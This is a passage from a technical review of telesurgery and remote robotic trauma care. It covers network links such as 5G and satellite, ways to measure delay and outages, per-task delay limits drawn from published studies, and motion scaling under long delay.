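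The robot's compressed video needed 5.2 Mbps, but the slow line had only 2 Mbps left for it after the equipment reserved 1 Mbps for commands. Packet loss, the share of packets that never arrive, rose from 0.042% to 4.82%. The network round trip stayed at 4 ms and the camera-to-screen delay at 92 ms, so measuring delay alone would not have revealed the problem.

Four residents complained of a coarse picture, three saw double, two had trouble with the 3D view and one saw horizontal lines. All the residents finished, but their mean time rose from 350 to 386 seconds, and the right-hand instrument travelled 7% further. Two expert surgeons who scored the residents' skill found no significant difference.

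The residents finished almost equally tired with the slow line and the fast one (3.54 and 3.60 on a ten-point scale). Their fatigue rose more with the slow line (1.37 points against 0.68), but they had started that run less tired (2.16 against 2.93). The larger rise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Akasaka and colleagues' conclusion that poor video may tire surgeons.

Reserving bandwidth for commands is still good design, because the robot keeps responding while the picture gets worse. But an ultrasound scan depends on the picture, and a loss of image quality that only slows stitching could hide the thin black line of blood that the specialist is looking for. Morohashi and colleagues also saw the image deteriorate at 5 Mbps and recommend at least 10 Mbps for that robot. Other robots will need different amounts, and the relevant speed at the scene is the upload speed, because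 the video travels from the patient to the specialist.

### The links a scene can have

*VISTA* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of link on one laboratory task. Fifteen trained operators used a robotic arm to place four objects on pegs within 300 seconds. Software made the video behave as if it had crossed each link, but left the operators' commands undisturbed. Jitter is the variation in delay from one moment to the next.

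| Imitated link | Bandwidth | Added video delay (jitter) | Packet loss | Successful attempts | Mean time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 100 Mbps | 3 ms (1 ms) | 0.01% | 97% | 80 s |
| Urban 5G | 20 Mbps | 35 ms (8 ms) | 0.5% | 79% | 117 s |
| Rural 4G | 5 Mbps | 150 ms (30 ms) | 2% | 35% | 211 s |
| Low-orbit satellite | 30 Mbps | 30 ms (10 ms) | 1.5% | 71% | 152 s |
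| Geostationary satellite | 10 Mbps | 600 ms (50 ms) | 0.5% | 12% | 255 s |

The low-orbit satellite link had more bandwidth and less delay than urban 5G, but operators did worse with it. It lost data in bursts, and during the worst bursts more than 85% of the displayed frames were repeats of an old picture. Operators then dropped objects, often while trying to line them up. Average picture quality is a poor guide to whether someone can do the task, because it was almost the same on the satellite link as on rural 4G, where only half as many attempts succeeded.

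**Public 5G** is the obvious first choice in a town. Messages cross the radio network, the operator's internal network and, in many cases, the public internet. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) models these parts for remote driving and finds that using the internet makes delay longer and more variable than placing the control centre inside the mobile operator's network. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* (Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory test in Ireland in which a round trip to the network's core took 297 ms, with 7.2% of packets lost, compared with 51 ms and 0.1% to a computer at its edge. A planner should therefore ask both whether the ambulance has 5G and where the specialist's console joins the network.

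Movement makes the connection less steady. Qureshi and colleagues reported an average delay of 12.9 ms on 5G and 76.9 ms on 4G in a Chinese ambulance driving at 30 km/h. These averages don't show when the delay rises. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that the delay of video frames tended to jump when the network passed a moving car from one mast to the next.

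Video calls from ambulances on older networks were much less reliable than hospital telesurgery connections. Qureshi and colleagues describe a Brussels study in which 14.6% of calls dropped out temporarily and 12.2% permanently. Reconnecting took between 38 seconds and almost six minutes. In Cleveland, stroke units treating 100 patients lost video six times, never for more than a minute. In a Berlin pilot study, sound and picture failed in 18 of 30 practice scenarios. 5G should be more reliable where there is coverage, but it will not fill the gaps between masts.

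**Private 5G** gives one organization its own network capacity. An ambulance on such a network reached upload speeds of 257 Mbps, far more than the Japanese robot needed. But it only works where someone has already built the network or where a vehicle brings a mast, so it is realistic for a military base or a long rescue operation but unlikely at an ordinary crash.

**Low-orbit satellites** reach places without mobile masts. At a height of about 550 km, the signal takes only about 7 ms to go up and down twice, and most of the measured delay comes from elsewhere. The delay can be longer to a hospital across town than to one abroad. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (Asad Ullah, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the Starlink satellite service from Oulu, Finland. The median round trip was 55 ms to Frankfurt but 90 ms to a server in Oulu, because the signal came down in Germany or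 Belgium and returned by land.

The same team drove a vehicle with a roof-mounted terminal along a 6 km route that included a motorway. Compared with when the vehicle was parked, the median round-trip time rose by only 9 ms and the upload speed fell by 3.2 Mbps from roughly 20 Mbps. But the connection dropped under a bridge and on slip roads lined with dense trees. The tests took place on dry days with mostly clear skies, so the connection could be worse in heavy rain or snow.

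*A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* (Ueda, Kanno and Sato, 2025) describes removing part of a pig's lung from 1,000 km away. The round-trip delay averaged about 130 ms. About every five minutes, the picture or the robot's response faltered for a few seconds, which works out to about 33 interruptions over the 2 hours and 44 minutes of the operation. The team suspects that torrential rain or switching between satellites caused them. The pig had no obvious organ damage, but it lay still under anaesthetic with an assistant surgeon beside it, and the satellite terminals were stationary.

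**Geostationary satellites** cover about a third of the Earth each, at the price of a long delay. They orbit 35,786 km above the equator. A command has to travel up and down, and so does the returning picture, so the signal covers that height four times:

4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.48 s

This is the minimum for two people directly beneath the satellite. At Toronto's latitude the satellite is at least 37,700 km away, so the minimum rises to about 0.50 s. Richter, Orosco and Yip (2019), in *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation*, cite a measured delay of 560.7 ± 16.5 ms between London and Toronto. (London is probably the city in Ontario, where a Canadian group worked on satellite telesurgery.) Better equipment might remove part of the extra 60 ms, but it cannot reduce the 0.50 s minimum, even when the two ends are in neighbouring towns.

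A Chinese team used a geostationary satellite for liver surgery between Lhasa and Beijing, with software to compensate for a delay above 600 ms, according to KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy*. Bandwidth also limits surgery by satellite. Satellite Today's *Satellite Latency No Problem For Surgeons* (2007) reports that Canadian researchers failed to operate below 3 Mbps and advised at least 5 Mbps.

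Deng and colleagues applied the whole 600 ms delay to the video, whereas a real satellite link splits the delay between the operator's commands and the returning video. The operator waits about as long in both cases to see a movement take effect, so the 12% success rate is reasonable evidence against steering directly over such a link, at least for operators without special training or software.

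A drone relay can carry radio signals over a hill or a ruined building. In 2006, a University of Washington team set up its Raven surgical robot outdoors in California and had surgeons control it through a small drone, without a living patient. Radio waves cross 10 km in about 0.03 ms, so the radios and video equipment cause nearly all the delay. The harder problem is keeping the drone in place throughout the treatment, with enough battery and a clear line of sight to both ends. Because that experiment is 20 years old, anyone planning a relay today should measure the delay and losses in wind, while the drone turns, and again when a second drone takes over.

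For an ambulance in a town, 5G with a low-orbit satellite as a second link looks like the best starting point. In remote areas, it looks better to make the satellite the main link and 5G the second. A geostationary link is worth carrying for vital signs, still images and approvals. On a battlefield, where any of these links may fail, planners should first work out what the robot can safely do without a link.

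### What a second link adds

Using two links at once prevents more interruptions if the links fail for different reasons. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose each of two links works 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. In a 40-minute mission, that comes to 0.24 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for a single link.

If a tenth of each link's failures disable both links at once, these shared failures take up 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures overlap by chance (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or 2.6 seconds per mission. The second link still cuts the lost time to a ninth, but almost all the remaining loss comes from shared causes. A third link would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too.

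An average of 2.6 seconds can also mislead. It could mean that 99 missions lose nothing and the hundredth loses more than four minutes.

It is easy to overlook a single cause that can cut several links at once. Two mobile operators may share a mast or the cable that connects it to the network. Both of the ambulance's modems may run off one power supply, or all the traffic may pass through one server. A bridge blocks the satellite signal but seldom the phone signal, while a long tunnel can block both. An engineer should trace each path from the robot to the specialist's console, then switch off one part at a time to see what still works.

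If the system sends every command over both links, the robot can act on the first copy to arrive and discard the other, so control continues without a gap when one link fails. If the system switches links only after it detects a failure, the operator loses control until the switch is complete. Commands and vital signs need little bandwidth, so sending them twice adds little load, but sending the video twice may overload a weak link.

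### Measuring the delay

The measurement method can affect the measured delay. An earlier test of the remotely driven vehicle measured a command delay of about 800 ms, but its sensor reacted only when a magnet passed it, so any unevenness in the motion could be counted as delay. The procedure below is to measure the total delay directly and then look for its causes.

Before use:

1. Set up the complete system, with its real video and its security switched on. The robot should accept only commands that it can verify as coming from the authorized console, unaltered and recent, and the system should encrypt commands, video and patient data. These checks take time, and so can the private network that carries them, so a test without them flatters the link.
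2. Film the operator's hand and screen together at 240 frames per second or more. Count the frames from the start of a hand movement to the start of the instrument's movement on the screen. A single camera captures the whole loop, so there are no clocks to match. Repeat this at least 100 times.
3. Measure the parts. For the network, follow Ueda and colleagues: the robot sends the time, the console returns it, and the robot compares it with its own clock. This gives the round trip but not which direction is slow. For that, both ends need synchronized clocks, for example from satellite navigation receivers.
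4. Drive the real routes at different times of day and in bad weather, with the usual equipment running. Small test messages sent once a second, like those in the Finnish drive, can miss short gaps and the queues that video creates.
5. Interrupt each link on purpose and record how long the system takes to notice and reconnect.

The logs should come from both ends, because neither end can record what failed to reach the other:

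| Where | What to log |
|---|---|
| Operator's console | Number and sending time of each command; arrival and display time of each video frame; frozen or repeated frames |
| Robot | Arrival time of each command; start of the movement; capture time of each frame |
| Each modem or radio | Link in use; signal strength; changes of mast or satellite; lost packets; reconnections |
| Vehicle | Position, speed and power supply |

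The results should include the median delay, the delay that 1% and 0.1% of messages exceed, the longest gap, and the number of gaps longer than the task allows. The mean is nearly useless here because it barely changes when the link freezes. A link with a delay of 130 ms that freezes for three seconds every five minutes will freeze eight times in 40 minutes, and each freeze is long enough for a needle to go too deep. If messages wait during each freeze and arrive when it ends, the mean rises only to 145 ms. If the messages are lost, they have no delay to record and the mean stays at 130 ms.

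An average loss rate is also a poor measure of a link, because the same rate can slow an operator much more when the losses come in longer outages. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) had 15 engineering students move pegs with a simulated surgical robot while software discarded some of their commands. A transfer normally took 22.1 seconds, and it took 26.6 seconds when 30% of commands were lost in short bursts. When the same share was lost in outages of up to a second, a transfer took 47.4 seconds, because the students could not tell when the robot would next respond. The video stayed perfect throughout the experiment, but a real link would degrade it too.

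During use, the system should continuously measure the delay and the age of the picture and show both to the specialist. A frozen image of an anaesthetized patient looks much like a live one, so a moving marker added at the camera is a simple way to reveal a freeze. The robot also needs its own timer to detect a failed link, because a warning sent from the far end may not arrive.

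## Setting the longest acceptable delay for each task

Published limits on delay in remote surgery range from 100 ms to 700 ms, so a remote specialist who knows that the total delay is 250 ms still does not know whether it is safe to start steering. A planner cannot simply pick one of these limits, because much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they counted the delay.

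### What delay does to the person steering

A delay means the specialist steers using an outdated image. By the time the tool appears to reach its target, it has moved past it by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the total delay. For example, a tool moving at 20 mm per second with a 300 ms delay is 6 mm beyond where it appears to be.

The specialist then corrects the error, and the correction is late too. A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Let *x* be the tool's distance from the target, and suppose the operator keeps moving it back at a speed proportional to the distance they last saw:

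d*x*/d*t* = −*K* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

*K* is how sharply the operator corrects, and *T* is the total delay plus the operator's reaction time. If *KT* is below about 0.37, the tool settles on the target without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings back and forth around the target by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow.

In this model, the operator can avoid overshoot only by lowering *K*, which means moving more slowly. With a reaction time of 250 ms, raising the total delay from 100 to 300 ms raises *T* from 350 to 550 ms, so the quickest approach without overshoot takes 57% longer. With practice, real operators do better than this because they learn to predict where their tool is, but they cannot predict when a patient will shiver.

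Short delays barely change the time to reach a target, but longer ones make the approach oscillate. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* suggests that this difference could explain much of the spread in published limits.

Operators who notice the swinging often start to move and wait, making a short movement and pausing until the picture catches up before making another. This is slow, but fairly safe if the target keeps still. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports that a remote suturing task without software assistance took 343 seconds at a delay of 5 ms, 405 at 300 ms, 517 at 600 ms and 707 at 900 ms. If the operators had made the same number of movements and only waited longer after each, every extra 300 ms would have added about the same time. The increases grew from about 60 to about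 110 to 190 seconds, so the operators were probably making more corrections as well.

Waiting helps much less when the target moves by itself. If tissue moves a distance *A* either side of its middle position, *f* times a second, then at a total delay *D* the largest gap between where it appears and where it is comes to

2*A* sin(π*fD*).

At a delay of 300 ms, a chest that moves 5 mm each way 12 times a minute can be 1.9 mm from where it appears. In an injured patient breathing 30 times a minute, the difference can reach 4.5 mm.

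### Still targets and generous limits

In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), 16 medical students cut tissue and drove a needle on the dV-Trainer, a virtual-reality simulator for robotic surgery, at delays from 0 to 1,000 ms in steps of 100 ms. They experienced the delays in random order without knowing which one they had, which reduces the effects of practice and expectation on the results better than most designs in this field. Later researchers usually cite the study for a delay limit of 200 ms.

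Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, recruited surgeons at three robotics congresses and randomly assigned each to a delay between 100 and 1,000 ms. The surgeons did four exercises once without delay and twice with it. Performance was measurably worse at delays of 300 ms or more, and few surgeons finished the exercises when the delay exceeded 700 ms. Surgeons tended to improve between the two delayed attempts, so part of the harm at a given delay came from lack of practice.

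Some older experiments arrived at longer limits, according to Qureshi and colleagues. A surgeon in Baltimore who guided a metal pin in Singapore judged delays under 700 ms acceptable. A Canadian team tried delays of up to a second on bench tasks and also freed an artery in a pig's chest. They saw little effect below 400 ms and put the maximum at about 600 ms. The surgeons who removed a woman's gallbladder across the Atlantic in 2001, with an average delay of 155 ms, estimated they could have tolerated about 300 ms.

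Experiments on still targets tend to result in long delay limits, because the operator can nearly always finish the task by waiting long enough. The operator has much less opportunity to wait when the patient is in an ambulance.

### A moving target

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues had 34 people use a prototype surgical robot at delays of up to 300 ms. The target was on a platform that moved 1 cm sideways 12 times a minute, roughly like breathing. The participants were medical students and residents who had never led an operation, surgeons with experience of keyhole surgery, and five senior surgeons who had operated with robots.

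| Average time for each task | No added delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch nine holes in order, one hand | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Pass a rope from hand to hand at marked points | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move five sticks, one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Move six rings, switching hands | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

Nankaku and colleagues concluded that up to 100 ms may be acceptable, because task times did not differ significantly between 70 and 100 ms but did between 100 and 150 ms. This reasoning is weak because the second step is 50 ms and the first only 30 ms, which made a significant difference more likely in the second. In the ring task, which the team considers the most important because real surgery needs both hands, each extra millisecond of delay added about 0.14 seconds in the first step and 0.15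 in the second, so there was no clear change at 100 ms. The stick task is better evidence for a threshold, since the increase per millisecond more than doubled there. Everyone was already slower at 70 ms than with no delay.

Participants also knew the delay and always worked through the delays from shortest to longest. Practice may therefore have hidden some of the harm at the longer delays, while tiredness would have exaggerated it.

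The result also depends on whether one measures time or errors. Dropped rings and other errors rose steeply only between delays of 200 and 300 ms. People seem to have maintained their accuracy by slowing down, which is reasonable during a planned operation but not while a patient is bleeding.

The 100 ms figure excludes the robot's own mechanical delay, which Nankaku and colleagues say is usually less than another 100 ms. The total delay at their proposed limit could therefore have been almost 200 ms, which is much closer to the simulator results than 100 ms is.

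### Pigs and cadavers

Some of the most confident claims come from experiments on whole animals and bodies. In Wang, Ai and colleagues (2025), *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, surgeons in Beijing performed 108 operations on pigs in Sanya, about 3,000 km away. The network round-trip time was about 50 ms, and the total delay was about 170 ms.

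Only a small part of this work tested longer delays, since 93 of the operations had no delay added to the link. Six experienced robotic surgeons completed every task they were set at 170, 270 and 320 ms, from simple instrument movements to removing part of a kidney. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, their ratings for time pressure rose from 1.8 at 170 ms to 3.2 at 320 ms, and for effort from 1.3 to 3.3. Mental demand, physical demand and frustration did not change significantly. With six surgeons and about a dozen comparisons, those two increases could be partly due to chance.

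Wang and colleagues call 320 ms the upper acceptable limit, but it is also the longest delay they tested. They stopped there because they judged that the extra load was already reducing safety, so the true limit could be higher or lower. Their bleeding tests, on a torn kidney vein and a torn pelvic artery, varied the bandwidth and not the delay. The surgeons stopped the bleeding even at 1 to 5 Mbps, but at 0.7 Mbps they struggled to recognize the tissue. The system also broke down twice because of heavy packet loss. Engineers repaired it promptly, but there may be nobody at a roadside who can do that.

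*Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* tested delays of up to 200 ms in pigs, with eight surgical advisers and eight trainees performing operations and bleeding tasks. Advisers tended to give lower ratings once the delay reached 150 ms, while trainees' ratings barely changed. If that difference is real, a trainee's sense that the robot feels fine is a poor safeguard against excessive delay.

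*Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 operations on cadavers by surgeons at the University of Illinois Chicago, carried out between Chicago and Bethesda, 681 miles apart. The surgeons removed 12 gallbladders and freed the right side of the colon 14 times. The robot contributed 50 ms of delay and the fibre link 28 ms, and the team added up to 300 ms to imitate a satellite link, for a maximum of 378 ms. A senior surgeon rated performance between 4 and 5 out of 5 throughout, and the ratings did not fall as the delay rose.

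The colon operations got faster at longer delays. Delay cannot speed up surgery, so the most likely explanation is that the surgeons improved with practice. Merchant, Bianco and colleagues add, in the journal version of *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, that only four surgeons took part and that each adapted quickly. This is decent evidence that a few experienced surgeons can learn to dissect at 378 ms, but poor evidence about the first ten minutes of an emergency, when the specialist on call may not have worked at that delay for months.

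Cadavers do not breathe or bleed, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their operating times exclude time spent controlling bleeding. They attribute the one bile duct injury to a poorly preserved body. Several investigators work for the companies that supplied the robot and the network. The link was also far steadier than a satellite link, with jitter of 0.03 ms and no packet loss. A surgeon who can adapt to a constant delay of a third of a second may not cope when the delay keeps changing.

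Bartlett told UIC, the university's news service, that the often-quoted 150 ms limit is conjecture and that nobody had done real experiments on tolerable delay. He is right to doubt the limit, but researchers had been running experiments on delay for two decades, and some of those had more participants and better controls than his.

Operations on people have also succeeded at fairly long delays. *Application of 5G technology to conduct tele-surgical robot-assisted laparoscopic radical cystectomy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the removal of a patient's bladder at an average total delay of 254 ms. In the operations between Asia and the Middle East, the delay peaked at 197 ms and the local surgeon never had to take over. A handful of planned operations like these can show that a delay is survivable, but not how often it would cause harm.

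### Driving the robot to the patient

A robot that must first reach the casualty needs a separate limit for driving. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot at delays from 0 to 500 ms. Drivers first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 ms. Brain-wave signals that accompany mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that drivers were working harder before the delay was long enough to worsen their driving.

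Chen and colleagues propose an early warning in the range of 100 to 200 ms and a maximum of 400 ms. Using two levels is a good idea, but I would not copy the numbers. They chose 400 ms because speed and brain signals did not differ significantly between 400 and 500 ms, but with ten people that is weak evidence that anyone had reached a limit. Driving was already worse at 300 ms. The proposed warning is also impractical because a robot with a normal total delay of 170 ms would set it off all day, and operators would learn to ignore it.

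### Why the limits disagree

| Study | Delay counted | Target | Basis for the limit | Limit or longest delay tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Set by the simulator | Virtual | Measured performance | Worse from 300 ms; hard to manage above 700 ms |
| Nankaku and colleagues | Network and video, without the robot's mechanics | Moving platform | Time | 100 ms |
| Wang and colleagues | Total | Live pigs | Completion and workload | 320 ms, the longest tried |
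| Bartlett and colleagues | Robot and network | Cadavers | Expert rating and time | No limit found up to 378 ms |
| Chen and colleagues | Added to driving commands | Simulated route | Speed, accuracy and brain signals | Worse between 200 and 300 ms |

Small studies can also miss harm caused by delay. Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, found no significant difference between local and remote surgery on model organs when the remote setup added 29 ms. The remote gallbladder task took 8% longer on average, but the study had only 11 surgeons, so the difference could be chance or a real slowdown.

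None of these experiments varied the delay much, but long outages slowed the engineering students in the simulated peg task far more than short bursts that lost the same share of commands. Limits measured at a constant delay are therefore probably too high for a moving ambulance.

In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a surgical journal, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) call the clinical claims over-optimistic. They consider delays under 200 ms ideal, 200 to 320 ms manageable with a good system, and anything longer clinically doubtful. They offer no new data, but their complaint about untested networks and surgeons' adaptation is fair. They also cite Wang and colleagues for the claim that suturing and tissue handling suffer beyond 320 ms, although that team tested no longer delays. Researchers in this field often treat the longest delay an earlier team tested as a threshold.

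### What the randomized trial adds

The best clinical evidence on remote surgery is *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, published in the *BMJ*. Five Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 72 patients who were having the prostate or part of a kidney removed to remote or local robotic surgery. Success meant completing the planned steps with no obvious injury to a large vessel or nearby organ, no switch to another method, and no postponement caused by the equipment.

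Of the patients who went through with their assigned surgery, the operation succeeded for all 32 in the remote group and 30 of 31 in the local group. The one failure happened before anaesthesia, when equipment crushed a cable. Including the patients who withdrew, the estimated success rate was 2 percentage points higher for remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Remote surgery met the investigators' preset standard, which was a success rate no more than 10 points lower than that of local surgery.

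Median blood loss was 50 mL in both groups. Remote operations took a median of 151.5 minutes and local ones 135, but the difference was not statistically significant. Remote surgeons reported a lower workload than local ones (29 against 48), though they knew which method they were using, and there is no obvious reason why distance would make surgery easier.

A margin of 10 points is wide for emergency care. Even with no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. If a failure had occurred in the trial, a surgeon in the room would have continued the operation from a back-up console, but the same failure at a roadside could kill the patient.

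The other conditions were just as favourable. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, engineers inspected the dedicated lines beforehand, and the hospitals excluded patients whose heart or circulation could not tolerate surgery, which would have ruled out a casualty in shock. In *Operacija pacienta, ki je od kirurga oddaljen 2.700 kilometrov* (2026), a Slovenian news report, Naeem Soomro, a urologist and member of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, said it is not yet clear whether remote surgery is as safe and effective in ordinary practice.

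The trial also provides little evidence about long delays, because its average network round trips were all under 50 ms. Wang and colleagues used the same model of robot, and their figures imply that the robot and video add about 120 ms. The total delay in the trial would then be roughly 140 to 170 ms, depending on the route.

### Does the limit depend on the alternative?

Longer delays may be acceptable before the patient reaches hospital, because a skilled surgeon slowed by delay may still do better than an unskilled person without it. The right limit therefore depends on who else could treat the patient.

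Nankaku and colleagues describe robotic surgeons working with up to 100 ms of delay as equal or superior to less experienced people working without delay, but their detailed results are less favorable. At 100 ms, the robotic surgeons, who had 17.6 years of surgical experience on average, worked at about the speed of students and residents with two hours of robot training. They were slower than the undelayed keyhole surgeons on all four tasks, though significantly so only on the rope task (42.9 seconds against 36.1). With only five robotic surgeons, the lack of a significant difference on the other tasks does not establish equality. At 150 ms, they were significantly slower than the keyhole surgeons on every task.

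Everyone in that comparison also used the robot, whereas the alternative at a crash is a paramedic working by hand, or nobody at all. Peg-and-ring tasks measure manual skill, but much of a surgeon's contribution is judgement. A surgeon can give advice over a video call almost as well with a second of delay. The argument therefore supports having the specialist steer the robot only when the task needs the specialist's manual skill.

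I think the longest acceptable delay depends on what care the patient would get without the robot. Suppose a specialist steering a clamp remotely stops the bleeding in 80 of 100 patients with a delay of 100 ms, 60 at 300 ms and 40 at 600 ms, while a medic pressing by hand stops it in 50. If a medic is there, the specialist should steer at 300 ms but not at 600 ms. If nobody is there, the specialist should steer even at 600 ms, because that is far better than doing nothing.

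But the robot might also be able to place the clamp by itself once the specialist has approved the spot. If it succeeds in 55 of 100 patients whatever the delay, steering at 600 ms is the wrong choice even when the patient is alone. Steering over a bad link becomes harder to justify as the robot can do more by itself.

A service has to make the comparison before the emergency, because a specialist watching someone bleed will nearly always feel that the case justifies a little more delay. If it wants a longer limit for patients who have no alternative, it should test that limit and write it down beforehand.

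### A procedure for setting the limits

Each task needs a warning level and a stop level for delay. At the warning level, the specialist starts no new risky movement and either finishes the current one or withdraws. At the stop level, the robot stops accepting steering commands, but this alone should not make it release a bleeding vessel it is holding.

1. Name the harm that a late movement causes, and measure it in millimetres, millilitres of blood or minutes.
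2. Calculate a first limit. If the tool may overrun by a distance *d* at speed *v*, and the specialist takes *r* to react, the total delay must be no more than *d*/*v* − *r*. Check the gap caused by a moving patient as well.
3. Test the actual robot with the specialists who will use it, on a phantom that moves and, where relevant, bleeds. Present the delays in random order without announcing them, and include the variation and outages recorded on the real routes.
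4. Record errors as well as time, and look at first attempts separately from practised ones.
5. Run the same test with the realistic alternatives, such as a paramedic working by hand under spoken guidance.
6. Set the stop level at the longest delay at which nearly all the specialists, and not just the average one, stay within the permitted error and still do better than the alternative.
7. Set the warning level above the system's normal delay, and far enough below the stop level to leave time to withdraw. The route logs show how quickly the delay tends to rise.

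The robot should compare these levels with the current delay rather than an average, which can hide a harmful freeze. When the robot is handling a needle, one late image should trigger the stop. With an ultrasound probe, it can wait a second or two before stopping. After a stop, steering should resume only once the delay has stayed below the warning level for perhaps ten seconds, or control will keep switching on and off.

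The values below are starting points for such tests. They come from the calculations and experiments above, and nobody has tried them on patients who have not yet reached hospital.

| Task | Main harm from delay | Warning level | Stop level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an ultrasound probe | Slow search, missed view | 300 ms | 600 ms |
| Steering a needle into the chest | Puncture too deep or off target | 200 ms | 250 ms |
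| Steering a clamp or pressure pad onto a vessel | Longer bleeding, damage beside the vessel | 200 ms | 300 ms |
| Changing an infusion remotely | Dose based on an old reading | Reading 15 s old | Reading 60 s old |

**The ultrasound probe** can have the longest delay limit of the three steered tools, provided that the robot limits the force on the skin. A late command then slows the scan or carries the probe past the view the specialist wanted. At 10 mm per second, a 600 ms delay makes the probe overshoot by 6 mm, and the specialist can move it back. None of the experiments above involved ultrasound, so the two levels are based on the simulator results of Perez and colleagues, with some margin below 700 ms.

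If the needle advances at 4 mm per second, may overrun by 2 mm, and the specialist reacts in 250 ms, the delay limit is 2/4 − 0.25 = 0.25 seconds. Halving the speed would raise the calculated limit to 750 ms, but faults rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms in the moving-target experiment, which is a reason not to allow the longer delay.

Breathing lowers the limit further. If the chest moves 5 mm each way 30 times a minute, keeping the gap within 2 mm requires a total delay below about 130 ms. The likely delay in the *BMJ* trial is longer than that, even on its shortest route. The 250 ms stop level therefore only makes sense if the needle guide rests on the chest and moves with it. Without that guide, the specialist should choose the spot and leave the movement to the robot.

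**Stopping a bleed** is different because slowness itself harms the patient. Suppose a patient is losing 500 mL a minute and placing a clamp takes two minutes with no signal delay. If a 150 ms delay slows the specialist as much as it slowed people moving rings, the patient loses about 440 mL more, nearly a tenth of an adult's blood. Tool overrun matters less, except near a nerve or a fragile vessel.

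Studies of bleeding in living animals have tested up to 200 ms of added delay, and pig operations without a bleeding test have gone up to 320 ms. Clamping therefore has a warning at 200 ms and a stop at 300 ms. It also has the strongest case of any task for a second, longer stop limit, perhaps 500 ms, for a patient who is alone with a robot that cannot place the clamp by itself. Once the clamp is holding, nobody needs to steer, so no delay limit applies until someone wants to move it.

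**Infusion** is barely affected by an extra second of delay on the link, because a drug may take a minute to change the blood pressure. An old reading is more dangerous, because the specialist may raise a dose that has already begun to work. The limits therefore apply to the age of the latest reading when the specialist's command reaches the pump. They cover only changes that the specialist makes remotely, since a controller beside the patient has its own, fresher measurements.

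## Controlling the robot when the delay is too long for direct control

A link through a geostationary satellite has a delay of at least half a second, which is above the stop level for steering a needle or a clamp. A specialist on such a link can still treat the patient if the robot takes over part of the control. This can range from only scaling down the specialist's movements to carrying out a whole step by itself once the specialist has approved it.

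### Moving the robot less than the hand

Surgical robots normally move the instrument less than the surgeon moves the hand, which makes fine work steadier. Under delay, reducing this ratio further also limits overshoot. If *h* is the position of the hand, *x* that of the tool, *s* the scale and *d* the delay, then in each small time step

*x*(*t* + *d*) − *x*(*t* + *d* − 1) = *s* · [*h*(*t*) − *h*(*t* − 1)].

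Suppose the hand moves at 40 mm per second, the total delay is 500 ms and the specialist reacts in 250 ms. The tool keeps moving for 750 ms after it reaches the target, so it overshoots by 30 mm without scaling and by 6 mm at a scale of 0.2. At that scale, however, moving the tool 40 mm takes five seconds instead of one. The hand also has to travel 200 mm, so the specialist may need to disengage the control, bring the hand back and re-engage it.

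In the earlier model of delayed steering, the scale multiplies *K*, which is how sharply the operator corrects. With a *K* of 2 per second and a *T* of 0.75 seconds, *KT* is 1.5, and the tool swings back and forth across the target for a long time before settling. A scale of 0.2 reduces *KT* to 0.3, which is low enough to prevent overshoot. This works only if the operator doesn't move the hand faster to make up for the smaller scale.

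In 2019, Richter and colleagues tested scaling with 17 people, who used a da Vinci surgical robot to move rings between pegs. The team scored errors by severity, from 1 point for touching a peg to 20 for knocking one down. They tested three constant scales, a scale that decreased near the pegs (positional scaling), and one that increased when the hand moved fast (velocity scaling).

| Added round-trip delay | Scale | Mean error score | Mean time |
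|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 4.5 | 44 s |
| 750 ms | 0.3 | 16.4 | 106 s |
| 750 ms | 0.2 | 13.2 | 93 s |
| 750 ms | 0.1 | 9.3 | 131 s |
| 750 ms | Positional | 12.3 | 116 s |
| 750 ms | Velocity | 9.3 | 113 s |

Velocity scaling reduced errors as much as a constant scale of 0.1 and took less time. Positional scaling did worse, partly because the software did not treat the robot's other arm as an obstacle. With positional scaling, people dropped seven rings while passing them between the arms, compared with two at a constant scale of 0.1.

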